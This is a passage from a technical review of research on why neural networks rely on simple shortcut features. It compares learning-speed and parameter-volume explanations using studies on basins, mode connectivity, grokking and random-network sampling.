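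In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) trained a network to score how useful examples would be for training a language model. They argue that an existing objective, which keeps rewarding higher relative scores for the best examples, made the network focus on easy features. Training it instead with squared error against a target score for each example reduced that focus, and the network's scores transferred better to new data.

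The 2026 reply weakens the claim that margins alone explain shortcuts, but it doesn't show that networks keep the first solution they learn. Its weights describe the best linear fit to the whole data distribution, which doesn't depend on the order in which the model learns features. Larger clusters make the model learn a feature faster and give that feature a larger final weight, so speed and final weight usually increase together. However, moving a cluster's centre further from the origin always makes the model learn its direction faster, but beyond a certain distance, moving it further reduces the final weight on that direction.

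## Are the competing solutions separate minima with their own basins?

Wolnitza and Dellen pictured a separate minimum for each cue, whereas the zero-loss solutions in the two-weight example formed a continuous line. Nobody can map the whole loss landscape of a real network, but Scimeca and colleagues explored parts of it using trained networks that relied on different cues. They pushed networks away from their solutions to see where further training took them, and they searched for low-loss paths between pairs of networks.

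### Which cues the networks preferred

The grid design borrows from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how easily people switch from one sorting rule to another. In the main version, every training image showed a triangle, a square or an ellipse, and the object's colour, shape, scale (size) and orientation each predicted the label on their own. A second version used photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues.

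Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers, the convolutional network ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine them. They trained each network ten times from different initial weights, and the results varied little between runs.

All three architectures used colour, scoring near 100% when the colour label counted as correct. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% on every other cue, which is the score expected of a network that uses only colour. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order, so the ranking below colour comes mainly from one architecture. When colour was removed from the redundant cues, the networks relied on scale instead.

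On the faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The preference was weaker, and none of the three cues fully explained how the networks classified the training images, so they probably also used something that nobody had labelled.

### How far a basin extends

To measure basins, Scimeca and colleagues first needed networks that used the less popular cues. They trained ResNet20 on the full grid of combinations, with labels that followed a single cue. A network that learns shape this way also classifies all the ambiguous images correctly, so it is a valid solution for them.

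They then added random noise to the network's parameters, retrained it for 50 epochs and tested which cue it used. The more noise it took to make the network switch cues, the larger they considered the original cue's basin. Networks that started with colour still used it after a lot of noise. Those that started with other cues switched to colour more often as the noise grew.

| Cue | Rank by preference | Rank by basin size | Parameters needed to learn the cue |
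|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

The networks that kept their cue after a little noise are decent evidence that these solutions have basins of attraction. A network that already uses shape doesn't quickly drift to colour, though a strong version of the flatness view predicts that it would. But 50 epochs is short enough that a slower drift could have gone unnoticed.

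The ranking is harder to interpret because shape has a larger basin than scale, but ResNet20 prefers scale. This mismatch could arise because the test explores the area around a finished solution, whereas ordinary training starts from random weights that may be far from both solutions.

Colour's first place is also less informative than it seems. Enough noise overwhelms the trained weights, so retraining effectively starts from a new random initialisation. We already know that networks starting from a random initialisation learn colour over the other features, so the result for large amounts of noise mostly repeats the preference experiment.

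The distance to the edge of a basin also doesn't determine its volume. If two basins were balls in a space of 273,000 parameters, and one had a radius 1% larger, its volume would be about 10¹¹⁸⁰ times as large. Real basins are unlikely to be balls, so a cue with the smaller measured distance could still have the larger basin by volume.

For faces, the basins ranked in the same order as the preferences, but this is weak support because the retrained networks hadn't settled on a clear cue after 50 epochs.

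### Complexity, flatness and the missing learning times

Scimeca and colleagues favour the volume account and argue that colour-based solutions are abundant because colour is a simple cue. To estimate how complex each cue is, they trained versions of ResNet20 with different widths and counted the parameters in the smallest one that learned the cue with less than 1% training error. Ranking the cues from fewest parameters to most gives exactly the networks' order of preference, including scale before shape.

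The parameter counts are less precise than they look. Those for colour, scale and shape differ by factors of about four, roughly the effect of doubling a network's width, so each feature may be just one step from the next in the widths tested. The counts also depend on training, because gradient descent might fail to find the right weights even if a small network could represent shape. A high count can therefore reflect difficulty in learning as well as complexity.

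None of the networks in this test learned orientation to the 1% standard. A standard ResNet20 has about 270,000 parameters, so the orientation-based network in the basin experiment may not have been a complete solution either.

The paper calls the preferred cues "easy-to-learn" but reports no convergence times. Convergence times for the networks trained on the full grid would have provided a good test of the speed account. Four cues have 24 possible orderings, so a match between the order of learning times and the order of preference would have been much stronger evidence than Wolnitza and Dellen's single pair.

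The flatness of the loss around each solution didn't predict the full order in which networks preferred features. Scimeca and colleagues plotted the loss and found it flatter around colour-based networks and steeper around orientation-based ones. They also estimated curvature by averaging how much the loss rose in 100 random directions. For the simple objects, it rose fastest around orientation-based networks. For faces, it rose fastest around gender-based networks, even though networks preferred gender to age.

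### Paths without a barrier

Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two trained networks. A simple curve between them is

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂

where t runs from 0 to 1 and ψ is a third set of parameters that bends the curve. Researchers keep the two ends fixed and adjust ψ to lower the loss along the curve. In 2018, two groups found that such paths between independently trained networks can keep the training loss close to zero. This is called mode connectivity. As the survey *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) puts it in mathematical terms, the settings with the lowest loss form a connected set. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that it is a misnomer to call the trained networks "local optima" at all.

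Networks trained in the same way probably use much the same cues, so these results alone don't show that a path can connect a network that uses colour to one that uses shape. Scimeca and colleagues therefore looked for curves between networks that used different cues, and found curves along which the loss on the ambiguous images stayed near zero. On images where the cues disagreed, the networks along the curve usually switched quickly from one cue to the other, and only once.

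On the curve from colour to orientation, the networks used colour until close to the orientation end. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that colour-based solutions are more abundant. The result is suggestive, but one curve can run a long way through a very thin region, and networks on a different curve might switch elsewhere.

These paths rule out the simplest account, in which high loss surrounds each solution. Both ends of a path can still be minima, since a minimum needn't be an isolated point. But a network that uses shape may keep doing so just because the loss is flat along the path, and not because a barrier separates it from a solution that uses colour.

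Noise in training could still carry a network along a level path, but changes in curvature could prevent this. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the surrounding landscape becomes more sharply curved along low-loss paths between trained networks. In a narrow valley, random steps land higher up the sides, which on average pushes the network back towards wider parts. Noisy training can therefore tend to stay near one end of the path even when the loss along the valley floor is constant. Testing whether the curvature also rises where a path switches from one cue to another would require networks known to use different cues.

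### When is the path straight?

In the squared-parameter version of the two-weight model, the straight path between two solutions crosses a loss barrier, but a curved path avoids it. The model's prediction for a positive label is u₁² + 0.5u₂². It uses only feature 1 when u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, and only feature 2 when u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1.41. Halfway along the straight line between these solutions, the prediction is 0.5 instead of 1 and the loss is 0.125, a quarter of the loss with both parameters at zero. The loss is zero everywhere on the ellipse u₁² + 0.5u₂² = 1, which connects the two solutions.

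Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They marked CIFAR-10 photographs with a small box whose position indicated the label. Networks trained with the box relied on it, and networks trained without it ignored it. Curved low-loss paths connected the two kinds of network, but straight ones did not, even after the researchers reordered the units to make the networks as similar as possible. Citing earlier theorems, they also state that a continuous low-loss path always exists between two such solutions if the networks have enough parameters.

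Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two networks, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered units, then the networks must rely on different features. They prove this for a simplified model with one hidden layer. Networks that rely on different features can still be connected by such a path. In the plain linear version of the two-weight model, a straight zero-loss line connects the solution that uses one feature to the solution that uses the other.

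They also tried to remove a network's reliance on the box by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 2,500 images without boxes. In one case, 60% of the original training images had contained the box. After fine-tuning with a medium learning rate, the network scored 75.7% on images without boxes but only 23.6% on images with boxes in random positions. None of the fine-tuning images contained a box, so relying on boxes caused no errors for the training to correct. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the network was trapped in its old solution.

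Lubana and colleagues then added two terms to the loss. One rewarded the network for having a barrier between its new parameters and its old ones, and the other rewarded it for representing images with and without boxes the same way. Accuracy with random boxes rose to 73.4%. Both terms were important, so crossing a barrier wasn't enough by itself.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths between networks trained in the usual way typically require either a shared early part of training or reordered units. In the experiments on entropic confinement, copies of a network were trained on the same batches up to a chosen epoch and on different batches afterwards. If they separated late enough, a straight low-loss path connected the final networks, and this separation could come well before training converged. Yunis extends the idea from the line between two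 such networks to the whole region between several. Early training therefore seems to determine roughly where a network will end up, although not necessarily which cue it will use.

Language models can learn different solutions even when they start from the same pretrained model. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. They performed similarly on ordinary test data, but on sentences designed to mislead, only some treated shared words as proof that one sentence followed from the other.

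Juneja and colleagues found that the loss stayed low along a straight line between the weights of two networks with the same strategy, but usually rose between networks with different strategies. They grouped the networks by these rises in loss, and the groups predicted a network's strategy far better than sharpness did. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, networks near the middle of a group moved closer to its centre as training continued, while some near the edge changed groups.

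Juneja and colleagues conclude that the groups occupy separate local minima that can trap training. The groups do persist, but the researchers tested only straight lines between solutions, and a curved path of low loss might connect the groups. They also use "basin" for a region in which the loss stays low along straight lines, which needn't be a basin of attraction.

### Cases where training does get stuck

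In a deep linear network, a solution that uses only some of the useful features is not a separate minimum. According to *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026), all minima of such a network's unregularised loss compute the same function, and every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which the loss can still decrease.

This isn't true of all networks. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can get stuck when fitting just three data points. For example, if the inputs are −0.95, 0 and 0.95 and the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1, two hidden units can fit the V shape exactly. But if the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow converges to the best straight line, no matter how many hidden units the network has. That line predicts 0.7 for all three inputs.

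This happens because small units turn much faster than they grow. Before the network's output has noticeably changed, all the units that can help fit the positive targets have turned to nearly the same direction, in which they respond to all three points. (Some units respond to none of the points and never move.) The aligned units then grow together and act like a single unit, which can only fit a straight line to these data. Fitting the V would require units that respond to only one side, and none are left. Adding a small unit with a negative output would increase the loss, whatever the unit's direction.

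Whether the final point is a true minimum depends on the initial weights. If every unit's output weight starts larger than the length of its input weights, the network ends at a local minimum. If the two are equal, it may end at a saddle. In this example, training can reach zero loss if some units start with smaller output weights, or if ReLU is replaced with a version that still responds slightly to negative inputs.

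A network that gets stuck at a higher training loss than necessary can still do well on new data. In a follow-up, *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024), Boursier and Flammarion gave networks with 10,000 hidden units noisy data that followed a linear rule with five inputs. With few examples, the networks fitted the noise. Beyond about 3,000 examples, they stopped close to the best linear rule and did much better on new data, even though a lower training loss was possible. Boursier and Flammarion also prove, under stricter assumptions, that a network stops there however long it trains.

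These results confirm that a network can stay at a simple solution when a better one exists. But they concern regression, where the network predicts a number, and Boursier and Flammarion leave open whether the same failure occurs in classification. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* proves that units also cluster in a few directions during classification. In one case it covers, the network still reaches zero loss, so clustering alone doesn't keep the network at a worse solution.

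Two redundant cues do not compete in these examples either. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) gives a case in which each feature does have its own minimum and basin. It analyses a single neuron trained to find hidden features in unlabelled data. If there are as many features as inputs, the neuron has two minima for each feature, one for each sign. There are 6 minima and 12 saddles with three inputs, and 20 minima and 58,004 saddles with ten.

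When there are many inputs, random initial weights are nearly perpendicular to every feature, so the neuron starts among the saddles, where the gradients are tiny. This slows learning, but the neuron doesn't get stuck there. Brito calculates that for symmetrically distributed features, learning time grows roughly as the cube of the number of inputs, divided by the square of that number's logarithm.

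Which feature the neuron learns depends on its initial weights. Brito assumes that it moves to the feature closest to those weights. Early in training, the pull towards a feature grows with the cube of the overlap between the weights and that feature, so the closest feature is also the one the neuron learns fastest. All the basins are the same size by symmetry, so basin size can't explain why a run finds one feature rather than another.

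### What basin size is evidence for

A large colour basin means that training leads to colour from many starting points. This is much of what the speed and volume accounts are meant to explain, and either account could be correct. In the perturbation experiment, noise damages a shape-based network and raises its loss, so the cues compete again. Colour may then win because the network learns it faster, or because more of the nearby solutions use it.

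The squared-parameter model lets us separate the two explanations. The settings with a loss below some small threshold form a thin elliptical ring, and feature 2 supplies more than half of the prediction in exactly half of the ring's area. Neither feature has an advantage in volume. Now suppose u₁ and u₂ start at random values between 0 and 0.1, and we slow down feature 1 by lowering the learning rate for u₁ alone:

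| Learning rate for u₁, relative to u₂ | Starting points that lead mainly to feature 2 | Low-loss area that uses mainly feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 35% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 93% | 50% |

The loss landscape is the same in all three rows, but feature 2's basin grows from almost nothing to nearly the whole starting region. In this example, learning speed determines basin size, and volume has no effect.

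A real network could behave differently, especially if noise moves it around after it has fitted the data, so basin size alone doesn't support either account. Learning more from Scimeca and colleagues' measurements would require repeating them after slowing the learning of colour without changing the loss landscape. If colour's basin shrank, learning speed would explain at least part of its size. If the basin stayed the same size, the volume account would look more plausible.

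## Do networks stay with the feature they learned first?

According to the speed account, a network that starts using one feature keeps using it. Testing this requires distinguishing three meanings of "learned". A network *represents* a feature if its inner layers carry information about it in any form. The feature is *decodable* if a simple classifier, usually a linear one, can recover it from those layers. The network *uses* the feature if changing it in the input changes the output. A feature can be decodable without being used, and it can be decodable before any training, as colour was in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks.

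The claim that networks stay with the feature they learned first is about which feature they use. Some networks clearly switch to a different feature, sometimes long after they fit every training example. Others add a second feature and keep using the first.

### Colour first, digits later

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They coloured 90% of the low digits red and 90% of the high digits green. The networks learned colour quickly, but the digit became the dominant feature later in training.

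The images with the wrong colour push the network to learn something besides colour. A network that uses only colour does best by giving the label that matches the colour a probability of 90%. This leaves a cross-entropy of about 0.33, nearly half of the 0.69 for guessing. The network can remove the remaining loss by learning digits or by memorising the exceptions. Random noise in the pixels strengthened the preference for colour, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because the network fits the noise instead of the digits.

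Smaller training batches weakened the preference. To explain this, Li and colleagues treat each training image as a player in a game that pushes the network towards colour or digits and tends to repeat whichever choice lowered its own loss. They prove that the players all eventually choose colour if every step uses the whole training set, and digits if each step uses a small random batch. However, they assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two features and that training follows the rules of the game.

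Their experiment shows a smaller difference than the theorems suggest. The network trained on the whole set at once scored 97.10% on new images, and the one trained in batches of 128 scored 98.06%. About a tenth of those images had the wrong colour. Even if every error was on a wrongly coloured image, the networks still labelled about 71% and 81% of those images by their digit, so both had mostly switched from using colour to using the digit.

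The network still encoded colour, though. Li and colleagues froze a trained network and refitted its final layer twice, once to identify the digit group and once to identify the colour, with a penalty that favoured using few units. Three of the 32 units in the last hidden layer were enough for the digit group, and one other unit was enough for the colour.

### Grokking

In that experiment, relying on colour left the network with training errors to correct. Grokking is more surprising because the network changes its solution after it has no training errors left. It first memorises the training examples and does badly on new ones. Then, often much later, it learns a general rule and does well on new ones too.

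Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied this mostly in small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They attribute the change to weight decay, the penalty on large parameters:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. Higher scores for the correct answers still lower the cross-entropy, but they usually require larger parameters. A circuit is efficient if it produces a high score from small parameters. If the general circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one.

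Varma and colleagues checked this logic in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each solution, and trained only the strength of each. Grokking appeared when the general table was slower to learn but more efficient. When both tables were learned at the same speed, the simulation did well on new examples from the start. When the general table was less efficient, the simulation never did well on them. Learning speed therefore determined which solution came first, but the simulation ended up with the more efficient one.

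The explanation also predicts that memorisation should be the more efficient solution below some critical number of training examples. Each extra example makes memorisation less efficient, whereas a general rule already covers it. To test this, Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned the general rule and trained them further on a small part of the same data. The networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on new examples fell almost to zero. As predicted, the final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

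This reversal, called ungrokking, is a more direct counterexample to persistence than grokking. The networks started with a solution that already fitted every remaining example, and they lost it without training on any new data.

But the change can take a long time. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical number. Many networks stayed at a middling accuracy on new examples for millions of epochs before they learned the full rule, and at least six were still at that level when training ended.

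Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking sometimes occurs without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. That effect may be the widening of the margin described earlier, which also favours solutions that produce high scores from small parameters.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that networks can switch from one strategy to another even when both give correct predictions. The networks first learned to work out answers from examples in their input (in-context learning). This faded as they came to rely on information stored in their parameters (in-weights learning). The switch occurred in networks of several sizes and on several datasets.

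The training loss was still falling during the change, so the network could still improve, but this doesn't explain why the improvement came from in-weights learning. According to Varma and colleagues, in-context learning faded only without weight decay. They suspect in-context learning is the more efficient strategy on large datasets. If so, weight decay can either preserve or remove the first solution, depending on which solution needs smaller parameters.

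This case resembles redundant cues more than the coloured digits do, because both strategies work on the training data. It is a serious problem for any version of the speed account in which a network stops changing once it has an adequate solution.

### Adding a feature without dropping the first

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how much a shortcut slows the learning of a core feature. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. In one version, the core feature was the product of ten entries and always equalled the label. The shortcut was the product of four other entries and matched the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The networks saw new examples throughout training, so they couldn't succeed by memorising.

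The network learned the shortcut first, which slowed its learning of the core feature. But it eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time.

The size of the delay follows from the error that the shortcut leaves. A network that makes the best use of the shortcut has an error of 1 − λ when the shortcut is right and λ when it is wrong. The average error is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 0.5 for guessing. The gradient towards the core feature shrinks in the same proportion, to 4λ(1 − λ) of its original size:

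| How often the shortcut is right | Average remaining error | Gradient towards the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.48 | 96% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The last row is the case of redundant cues, where the gradient approaches zero without quite reaching it.

Learning the core feature did not remove the shortcut from the network. Separate groups of hidden units computed the two features, and the units for the shortcut mostly kept computing it. The shortcut became harder to decode as the network learned the core feature if it was right only about 60% of the time, but it stayed decodable no matter how long training continued if it was right much more often.

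Qiu and colleagues' loss formula also shows why training does little to remove a good shortcut. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, its best contribution to the network's score is ln 9, or about 2.2, before the network has learned the core feature. As the core feature's contribution grows, the shortcut's best contribution falls, but only to half that, about 1.1. (The paper gives the limit as zero, which doesn't follow from the formula.) By then the core feature determines the answer whenever the two conflict, and the shortcut only changes the network's confidence.

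In another version, Qiu and colleagues used functions that networks learn in stages, from simple parts to complex ones. There the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. It did not learn either feature in full before the other, so there is no clear answer to whether it stays with the one it learned first.

### Decodable but not used

A network that keeps relying on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature in its inner layers. One way to check is to freeze every layer except the last, then retrain that layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced this method as a remedy for shortcuts. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary of that paper, ordinary training produces the core feature in the inner layers as long as the shortcut isn't perfectly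 predictive.

In their own experiments, retraining mainly reduced the last layer's weights on the units that carried the shortcut, and it helped most in the early stages of training. This suggests that the network had the core feature available but gave it too little weight.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical and other data. They found that it can improve accuracy for the groups on which a network does worst, but that the retrained network can still rely on shortcuts.

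There is less evidence for perfectly redundant cues. In Shah and colleagues' images of digits paired with photographs, the networks' answers depended only on the digits. Yunis used the same dataset to train a series of small networks, blocking each one from using the three strongest directions in each weight matrix of the networks before it. Swapping the digits made almost every answer from the early networks wrong. Later networks relied heavily on the photographs, so the architecture could extract the information in them.

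Yunis also used a linear classifier to tell from the networks' middle layers whether the photograph showed a car or a truck. Its accuracy was 65.1% for five early networks and 69.3% for five late ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that networks can carry some information about the photographs even when their answers hardly depend on it.

But it isn't good evidence that training put the information there, because Yunis compared early networks with late ones, not with untrained ones, and even random layers preserve much of the information in an image. Some of the early networks may also have come from rounds that already blocked a few directions. Yunis adds that both accuracies are probably too high, because the decoder was almost as large as the network.

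### Can a strong shortcut help?

Qiu and colleagues found that a better shortcut delays learning of the core feature. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found the reverse in some small transformers. The input was five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang counted a run as successful if the network at any point got all 2,048 test examples right. The shortcut was misleading in every test example.

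| How often the shortcut is right in training | Successful runs, one layer and one attention head | Successful runs, two layers and two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

They argue that the shortcut saturates. As in gradient starvation, the 90% of examples that the shortcut gets right soon produce almost no gradient. The other 10% then dominate training and can only push the network away from the shortcut. By this argument, the gradient from these misleading examples should be at least nine times as large as the gradient from the rest. In the two-layer networks, it was about 17 times as large at the end of training.

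The ratio was also 8.8 times as large in the one-layer networks, none of which succeeded, so a larger ratio isn't enough by itself for a network to succeed. The ratio grows mainly because the majority's gradient shrinks. This gives the misleading examples more relative influence, but doesn't explain why the network would do better than one trained without a useful shortcut.

Alternatively, the shortcut may be a step towards the true rule. To tell whether a sum is odd, a network needs to know which of its numbers are odd, and using the shortcut requires learning this for one of them. When the shortcut is right 50% of the time, no single number helps predict the label. This would also explain why a shortcut that was usually wrong helped. When the label was the sum's remainder after division by three and the shortcut was the first number's remainder, 93% of two-layer, two-head runs succeeded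 with a shortcut that was right 15% of the time, and 90% succeeded with one that was right half the time. None succeeded when it was right a third of the time, which is chance. Repeating the experiment with a shortcut unrelated to the sum would help distinguish between the explanations.

When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks trained with four times the weight decay reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying almost completely on the shortcut. A second layer didn't always help. When the label and the shortcut were remainders after division by three and the shortcut came from the largest number, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer network.

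### Very long training

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* proves that longer training can give a neglected feature less of a chance, rather than more. The proof concerns points in four clusters, two on the horizontal axis with one label and two on the vertical axis with the other. If the initial weights are small, the hidden units that grow first point towards the four clusters. Training with cross-entropy keeps enlarging these units even after the network classifies every point correctly, so the contribution of everything else becomes negligible by comparison. The proof relies on an assumption about how a network with just four units behaves, which the paper supports with experiments.

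The same work tested the idea on digits paired with photographs, this time with ten classes. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 for 256 epochs and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the photographs from the network's last layer. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% when the network was trained on photographs alone. Between epochs 64 and 256, accuracy on the paired images fell by about 8 percentage points.

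That fall in accuracy appeared only when the researchers lightly penalised large weights in the linear classifier. Without the penalty, accuracy held steady but the classifier's weights became much larger. The network therefore still represented the photographs late in training, but the signal had become weaker relative to the rest of the layer.

### When the first feature lasts

The squared-parameter model from earlier shows how these pressures can determine whether a network keeps its first feature. Its prediction for a positive label is u₁² + 0.5u₂², so producing the same output with feature 2 takes twice the total squared parameters. If the model already relies on feature 2, with u₂² = 2 and u₁² = 0.0001, it continues to rely on it when there is no weight decay.

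Weight decay of strength α shrinks u₂ slightly, until the remaining error r equals α. That error pushes u₁ up at a rate of 2αu₁, while weight decay pulls it down at only αu₁. Feature 1 therefore grows and gradually replaces feature 2:

| Weight decay α | Time until feature 1 supplies half the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 0.0001 | About 50,000 |
| 0.001 | About 5,000 |
| 0.01 | About 500 |

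The model would need only about 7 units of time to learn feature 2 from a starting value of 0.0001. If it had learned feature 1 first, the remaining error would be α/2. That is too small to keep u₂ from shrinking, so the model would keep feature 1 permanently.

When cues are redundant, a network can keep the feature it learned first either because that feature is also the more efficient one or because training ends before a slow pressure can shift the network to another. Early stopping makes the second case common.

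A network is under more pressure to change when its first feature leaves training errors, but it doesn't always change. The one-layer transformers kept their shortcut for 15,000 epochs, and most of Wolnitza and Dellen's ten-layer networks kept the pattern. A network can also memorise the exceptions instead of learning another feature, as Shah and colleagues' networks did.

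## Does speed explain the choice, or does the share of parameter space each solution fills?

Most of the networks described so far relied on the simpler cue, which they probably also learned faster. The volume account explains the same preference without relying on learning speed. If most of the parameter settings that fit the training images use colour, even guessing settings at random until one fits will usually produce a network that uses colour.

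### Why random networks tend to be simple

The argument starts from what *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* calls the parameter-function map, which takes each parameter setting θ to the function f that the network then computes. Many settings give the same function. If we draw θ at random, the probability P(f) of getting f therefore measures how much of parameter space f fills. A result from algorithmic information theory puts a ceiling on it:

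P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1 and labelling by shape takes 20 more bits to describe than labelling by colour, the upper bound for shape is about a million times lower than the one for colour.

An upper bound on probability stops complex functions from being common, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are. To test whether they are, the researchers used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the network can compute almost any of them. The researchers drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. The frequent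 functions were all simple, as measured by how much a compression algorithm could shorten the list of their 128 outputs. The formula that fits the counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1%.

Requiring the network to fit the training data rules out some functions and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. When colour and shape are redundant cues, labelling by either one fits the data. Random search would therefore find the two solutions in the ratio P(colour) to P(shape), however many training images there are. Gradient descent would do the same only if it sampled roughly evenly from the parameter settings that fit the data, and the paper assumes that it does.

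### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times on the same 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones. They stopped each run when the network first classified every training image correctly, then recorded how it labelled 100 new images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. They also estimated how likely a random network that fits the training images is to produce each labelling. Drawing random networks until one fitted all 10,000 images would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width.

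Training and random sampling mostly produced the same labellings, with similar probabilities. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The average error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for random ones.

This agreement is impressive, but the 913 successes aren't separate pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling follows from how often each image is misclassified. The result may mostly show that the same few digits are hard for both methods.

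The agreement also broke down when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random draws. Labellings that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the random draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. They suggest that volume predicts the result of training only when the volumes differ enough to outweigh everything else. If so, volume might determine whether a network learns a very simple cue or a very complex one, but be a poor guide when the cues are closer in complexity.

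In a later paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues changed the share of parameter space that each function fills. They again used networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, but with tanh units (smooth, S-shaped activation functions). In these networks, larger random weights make complex functions more common. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested it on the other 64. With small initial weights, the networks usually found functions simpler than the target. With weights eight times larger, they usually found functions more complex than the target and made many more errors when the target was simple.

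Even with the larger weights, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That wasn't enough to outweigh the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so complex functions are more probable in total unless the probability of each function halves just as quickly.

This is better evidence for the volume account than a correlation, since changing the volumes changed which solutions training found. But the experiment changed volume and learning dynamics together, because larger initial weights also change the course of training. The calculations for linear networks showed that the size of the initial weights strongly affects how completely a network learns one feature before the next.

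### Guess and check

Guess and check removes the learning dynamics altogether, but researchers have used it only on tiny datasets because it takes so many random draws to find a network that fits. If a random network's answers were like coin tosses, fitting 16 examples with two possible labels would take about 65,000 draws, and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues used this method to argue that gradient descent contributes little to how well networks do on new data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks that had to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 using 16 training images. With the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues used, trained networks scored 83.6% on new images and random ones 82.8%. With standard initial weights, the trained networks scored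 96.3%, but the random ones did no better than before.

The difference comes from where training stops. Chiang and colleagues drew every weight from the range −1 to 1, which is large for such a network. The network's outputs are then large too, so once it classifies the images correctly, the loss is tiny and almost no gradient remains. Training effectively ends at the first solution that fits. With smaller weights, the loss is still substantial when the network first fits the images, so training continues and widens the margin.

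Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found, at the standard weight scale. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved almost all of them on new images. They ended up about as accurate as networks trained in the usual way. This counts against the volume account, because gradient descent moved from typical solutions to much rarer ones. It also counts against the simplest version of the speed account, in which a network keeps the first solution that classifies every training image correctly. The speed account has to define an adequate solution by its loss instead.

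### Counting networks instead of guessing

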